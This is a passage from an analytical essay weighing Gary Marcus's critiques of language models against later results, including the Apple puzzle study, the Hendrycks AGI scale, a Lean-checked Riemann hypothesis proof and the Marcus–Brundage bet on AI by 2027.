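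| Making things up | o3 worse than some predecessors (2025) | 15–60% hallucination with source articles supplied (cited in 2025) |

The results in the table are from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released stronger models since then.

### Apple's puzzle study

In June 2025 Marcus found what he considered much stronger evidence. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. Some of the same researchers had published a study of math word problems the year before. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus had quoted their finding that changing the names in a problem could alter results by about 10%.

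The best-known puzzle in the new study was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk cannot sit on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 and eight need 255. The models had to write out the full list of moves, and a program checked each one. The researchers tested each model 25 times at each puzzle size.

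On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on larger ones. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less intermediate work, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution algorithm made no real difference.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the study "pretty devastating". He pointed out that Claude solved under 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight disks. Herbert Simon, he noted, had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. Marcus admitted that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that an AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability.

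Chan reran the Hanoi test and read the models' output. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution was too long to work out by hand. It gave the correct algorithm, then a wrong list of moves without working through it. A simpler explanation for the drop in intermediate work is therefore that the model was no longer attempting to solve the puzzle in the required way. With 15 disks, the 32,767 moves would exceed its output limit.

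In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus conceded that length was a problem for the largest puzzles, but said the 255 moves needed for eight disks were well within the limits. He was right about that. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper, and reported that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. In a later experiment, reported in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no model ran out of space with up to eight disks.

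Occasional errors don't fully explain the collapse either. If every move had the same small chance of error, a model that solved 80% of seven-disk puzzles should solve about 64% of eight-disk puzzles, because the solution is about twice as long. Claude's results fell much further.

River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, had a worse flaw. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the comment as a joke full of mathematical errors, but *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*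 (2025) confirmed that some of the puzzles had no solution. Apple's researchers dropped those cases and replied that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, when the solution takes 11 moves.

Chan noticed that the models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when he called it by a familiar name, such as "missionaries and cannibals", than when it was about actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right answer after their written reasoning had failed to reach it. Chan took this as a sign that they had memorised a solution, which helps Marcus's case.

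The two men disagreed most about programs. Lawsen had asked several models to write a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle. Nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran only a few trials. Chan argued that a model that writes such a program understands the puzzle, and that it makes little sense to judge AI systems without tools that products such as ChatGPT already include. Marcus counted the programs as a win for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In April 2026 he claimed "vindication" for the Apple paper in the subtitle of a post listed by AI Fans' *Gary Marcus*.

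The Apple study is good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures by themselves, but it is weak evidence about AGI, because a person solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks would also be better off writing a program.

### Old errors and new errors of the same kind

Within a few years, later models had stopped making most of the errors on which Marcus built his case. GPT-4 answered the 15 prompts, and o1 could list the states, which GPT-4o could not do.

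His predictions about kinds of error were more accurate. In December 2022 he had forecast that GPT-4 would still make "shake-your-head stupid errors" and that fluent hallucinations would remain common. In late 2025 Marcus summed up the three years since as "Hundreds of models, always the same failure modes". One of his new examples was a confused conversation about a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. OpenAI researchers Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) likewise wrote in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination persisted "even in state-of-the-art systems". In 2026, leading models still lost marks on altered puzzles, such as the river crossing with a dove in *GIM*.

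But this prediction is easier to fulfil, because any system that sometimes makes mistakes will produce new examples. How often the mistakes happen matters much more, and Marcus's examples can't show that. The hallucination rates he cited come from different tests, so they can't show a trend. A better check would be to give successive models new questions of the same type and difficulty each year. If Marcus was right about a lasting weakness, their scores should stay low.

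The survival of a kind of error also doesn't show that it is "inherent to the technology", as Marcus believes. Kalai and colleagues blamed hallucinations on training methods and tests that reward a guess more than an admission of uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the example of a model that has to fill in the surname after "my friend Mr." The model can't know the answer, but "Smith" will sometimes be right, and training rewards correct guesses. If that is the main cause, developers could reduce hallucinations by rewarding models for saying that they don't know, without replacing language models.

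## How the claim that GPT-4 was early AGI looks in 2026

Marcus's examples show where language models were unreliable, but they can't settle whether GPT-4 was an early AGI, because "early" can mean several things. It could mean that GPT-4 was already an AGI, as an early car is already a car. It could also mean that GPT-4 had a small amount of general intelligence. Or it could mean that GPT-4 was a step towards AGI without being one itself, as gliders were a step towards powered aircraft.

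### GPT-4's score against an educated adult

Judging whether a system is AGI, or how close it comes, requires a scale, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed one. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors.

The scale is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. It has ten areas worth 10 points each, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is divided into induction (4 points), deduction (2), theory of mind, or working out what other people believe (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). A system needs all 100 points to count as an AGI.

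| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

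By this standard, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 was an AGI. Bubeck had not claimed that GPT-4 was an AGI in the strict sense, because it had no lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise gave GPT-4 no points for storing memories.

GPT-4's total is low partly because at least 28 of the points require images or sound, which early GPT-4 could not handle. On the other 72 points it scored only 27. Its zero for reasoning is the most awkward result for the Microsoft team, who had based their case on how GPT-4 handled new problems. Bubeck had also told Microsoft Research that he could not distinguish GPT-4's theory of mind from an adult's, and described getting thoughtful advice from it after an argument with his wife. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero out of two points for theory of mind. The zero for reasoning suggests that GPT-4 reasoned well below the level of an educated adult. It doesn't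 prove that the Microsoft team saw no reasoning, because Hendrycks and colleagues score in whole points and a weak ability may earn nothing.

The claim that GPT-4 had a low degree of general intelligence holds up better. A pocket calculator would score perhaps a point or two on this scale, for arithmetic, while GPT-4 scored 27. That gap measures the difference in breadth that Marcus's calculator comparison left out.

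GPT-4's score of 27 points depends on weighting the areas equally and adding them up. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) questioned whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent, however many points it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with 90 points could still suffer from "amnesia". If general intelligence is a sum of abilities, GPT-4 had about a quarter of it, but if those abilities must also work together, the score may describe a collection of useful skills rather than a small amount of AGI.

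The scale also gives some weight to reliability, Marcus's main concern. Avoiding hallucinations is worth 4 points, and both models scored zero on it. A model with full marks for everything else would score 96 and still not count as an AGI.

OpenAI's models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, which got no point for adaptation, the ability to infer unstated rules from feedback. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, did very well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests a similar ability by having a model work out how unfamiliar game environments behave. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% when the testing software also preserved its reasoning between requests.

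These scores show how much a model can gain from keeping its earlier work, at least within one task, but they don't convert into points on the Hendrycks scale.

### Bubeck's test and the Riemann hypothesis

Whether GPT-4 was a step towards AGI depends on what developers built afterwards. In his 2023 interview with Microsoft Research, Bubeck said he would look for a system that could discover new knowledge, such as a proof of a theorem that no human knew how to prove. GPT-4 could not do this. Once a system could, he said, there would be "just no ambiguity". He thought this plausible but was not sure it would happen.

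He then imagined GPT-5 using concepts no human could understand to prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He wondered whether such a proof would be what people had wanted, and suggested that this might be the real test of intelligence.

Something very similar happened in November 2026 with a different company's model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line in the complex plane with real part 1/2. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

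Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a human-readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, already contained a carefully vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written programs checked the exported proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

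This evidence avoids the two main problems with the Sparks experiments. Outsiders could not rerun early GPT-4, but anyone with enough computing power can recheck Alpöge's proof without access to Claude. Claude also could not plausibly have memorised a proof from its training data, because nobody had one.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing." He stressed that Alpöge, a very talented mathematician, had guided Claude for months, and he thought current AI could not have found the proof alone. He argued that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician.

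Marcus was right to correct people who thought Claude had worked alone. But his argument holds AGI to too high a standard. The definition he signed in 2025 sets the bar at the level of a well-educated adult, and no human had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years. An AGI that met that definition could easily need an expert's help with the proof.

Other results have also given Bubeck his demonstration, and they needed less guidance. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasted Alpöge's months of work with 377 results OpenAI released in October 2026, most from a single prompt. In September, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and formalised its results in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported.

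Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, said that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He was replying to the suspicion that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his comment, which added that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

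In 2023, Marcus wrote that people could not rely on GPT-4 to guide scientific discovery. He was right about GPT-4, but his objection now looks like a poor reason to doubt where such models were leading, at least in mathematics.

### What developers added after GPT-4

These proofs support the idea that GPT-4 was on a path to AGI only if it had enough in common with the systems that produced them. In 2023, both sides expected AGI to need something new. Marcus wanted machinery for manipulating symbols, and Bubeck wanted a different way of generating answers. Bubeck also told Microsoft Research that to discover new facts, a system would need a simulator where it could run experiments and produce its own data.

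Reinforcement learning and long intermediate work supply part of what Bubeck asked for, because they let a reasoning model try an approach and abandon it. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can serve as the simulator, since it can check whether a step the model proposes is valid. These additions are substantial, so GPT-4's successors did not succeed through greater size alone. But developers added them to language models and did not have to start over with a different kind of system.

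Marcus sees GPT-6 Astra as support for his case for symbolic world models. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar environments into compact symbolic models, writing the game mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus wrote that he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often against hostility, and that it was "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product create and use them.

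Marcus has good reason to be pleased, because explicit symbols were part of some of Astra's most impressive work. But ARC Prize says the model developed the shorthand itself. If OpenAI's engineers built no separate symbolic component, then a language model learned an ability Marcus thought such models lacked, which would count against his view that they were an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI. A symbolic component built by the engineers would instead strengthen his case for combining neural networks with symbols. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to show which happened, and Marcus complained about this in the same post.

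GPT-4 therefore looks like an early step towards machines that make discoveries in mathematics. Whether the same path leads to AGI depends on work that is harder to check. Marcus suspected that Astra would perform best where a computer can verify the answer. Yudkowsky, who is far more alarmed about AI, likewise expected the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". No program can check, the way Lean checks a proof, whether a biography is engaging or a business decision is wise.

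### The 2026 argument over whether AGI has arrived

By 2026 some researchers were arguing that AI had already reached the human level. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the case in a Nature essay with the words "the evidence is clear" in its title. Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro published a short response in the journal and a longer version online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In the longer version, they objected that the essay relied on benchmark results and treated success on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, as evidence of AGI. They said programs had passed versions of that test by exploiting gullible judges.

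They mainly argued that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs that included people from those that didn't, even when the pictures were new to them, but nobody concludes that pigeons can reason flexibly. The three authors also cited a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models' ratings often matched people's, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

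The news study is more relevant than the pigeon example because it found a difference in behaviour as well as in process. A system that stays confident when the evidence is poor will make mistakes that a careful person would avoid. The pigeon example shows only that one narrow skill proves little, so it is less persuasive against a system that can write programs and prove theorems.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cited economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Using such evidence fits poorly with their complaint that others had redefined AGI in economic terms, and with the definition Marcus had signed a few months earlier, which deliberately separated human-level ability from economic value. The two can differ because firms can be slow to adopt a capable system.

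On mathematics, they discounted AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős. They wrote that some of the problems had stayed open because few people worked on them, and that the models had mainly searched and recombined known techniques. A lack of attention can't explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open. Recombination might explain part of the proof, since one number theorist told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can judge how new its ideas are.

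When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) pointed out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this was a claim about history, not a report that Astra had passed a test for AGI. Brockman's wording resembles the Sparks paper's "could reasonably be viewed as", and like that claim it can't be disproved, because no result would show that an era had not begun.

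Marcus responded to Brockman in a post on Astra that he labelled very tentative. He called the model impressive and accepted reports that it was a genuine advance. He did not accept that success on ARC-AGI-3 proved AGI, despite the test's name, and he expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He thought the key question was how robust its symbolic abilities were. He also noted that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received early access, much as in 2023.

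Marcus's basic position had changed little. At an event in December 2025, he said that large language models were not AGI but gave people a chance to think about what living with AGI would be like, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has also made a prediction that other people can judge. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The tasks are:

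- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it without inventing anything
- read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of New York Times obituaries, without obvious hallucinations
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
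- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

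A panel that Marcus and Brundage both accept will decide the result. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built a product for it. Different systems may do different tasks, but ten entirely separate systems would not qualify. After a mathematician raised concerns about the last task, they limited it to 20 papers that rely mostly on results already in formal libraries, all of which the AI has to convert.

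An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus, a prediction site, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In September 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them.

That is the view of one party to the bet, and he wrote it before the Riemann proof and OpenAI's October results. Alpöge's months of guidance probably mean the Riemann proof doesn't count as a discovery with little human involvement, but the judges could reasonably consider some of OpenAI's results. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that AI is close to completing the video game task, although the bet requires it to handle almost any new game, not just one collection of environments. A huge Lean proof suggests that AI can formalise difficult mathematics, but the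 judges will want to see 20 ordinary papers from different fields.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it, because Brundage would lose even if AI did seven tasks and missed only the prize-level books, screenplays and discoveries. Very few well-educated adults could do any of those three.
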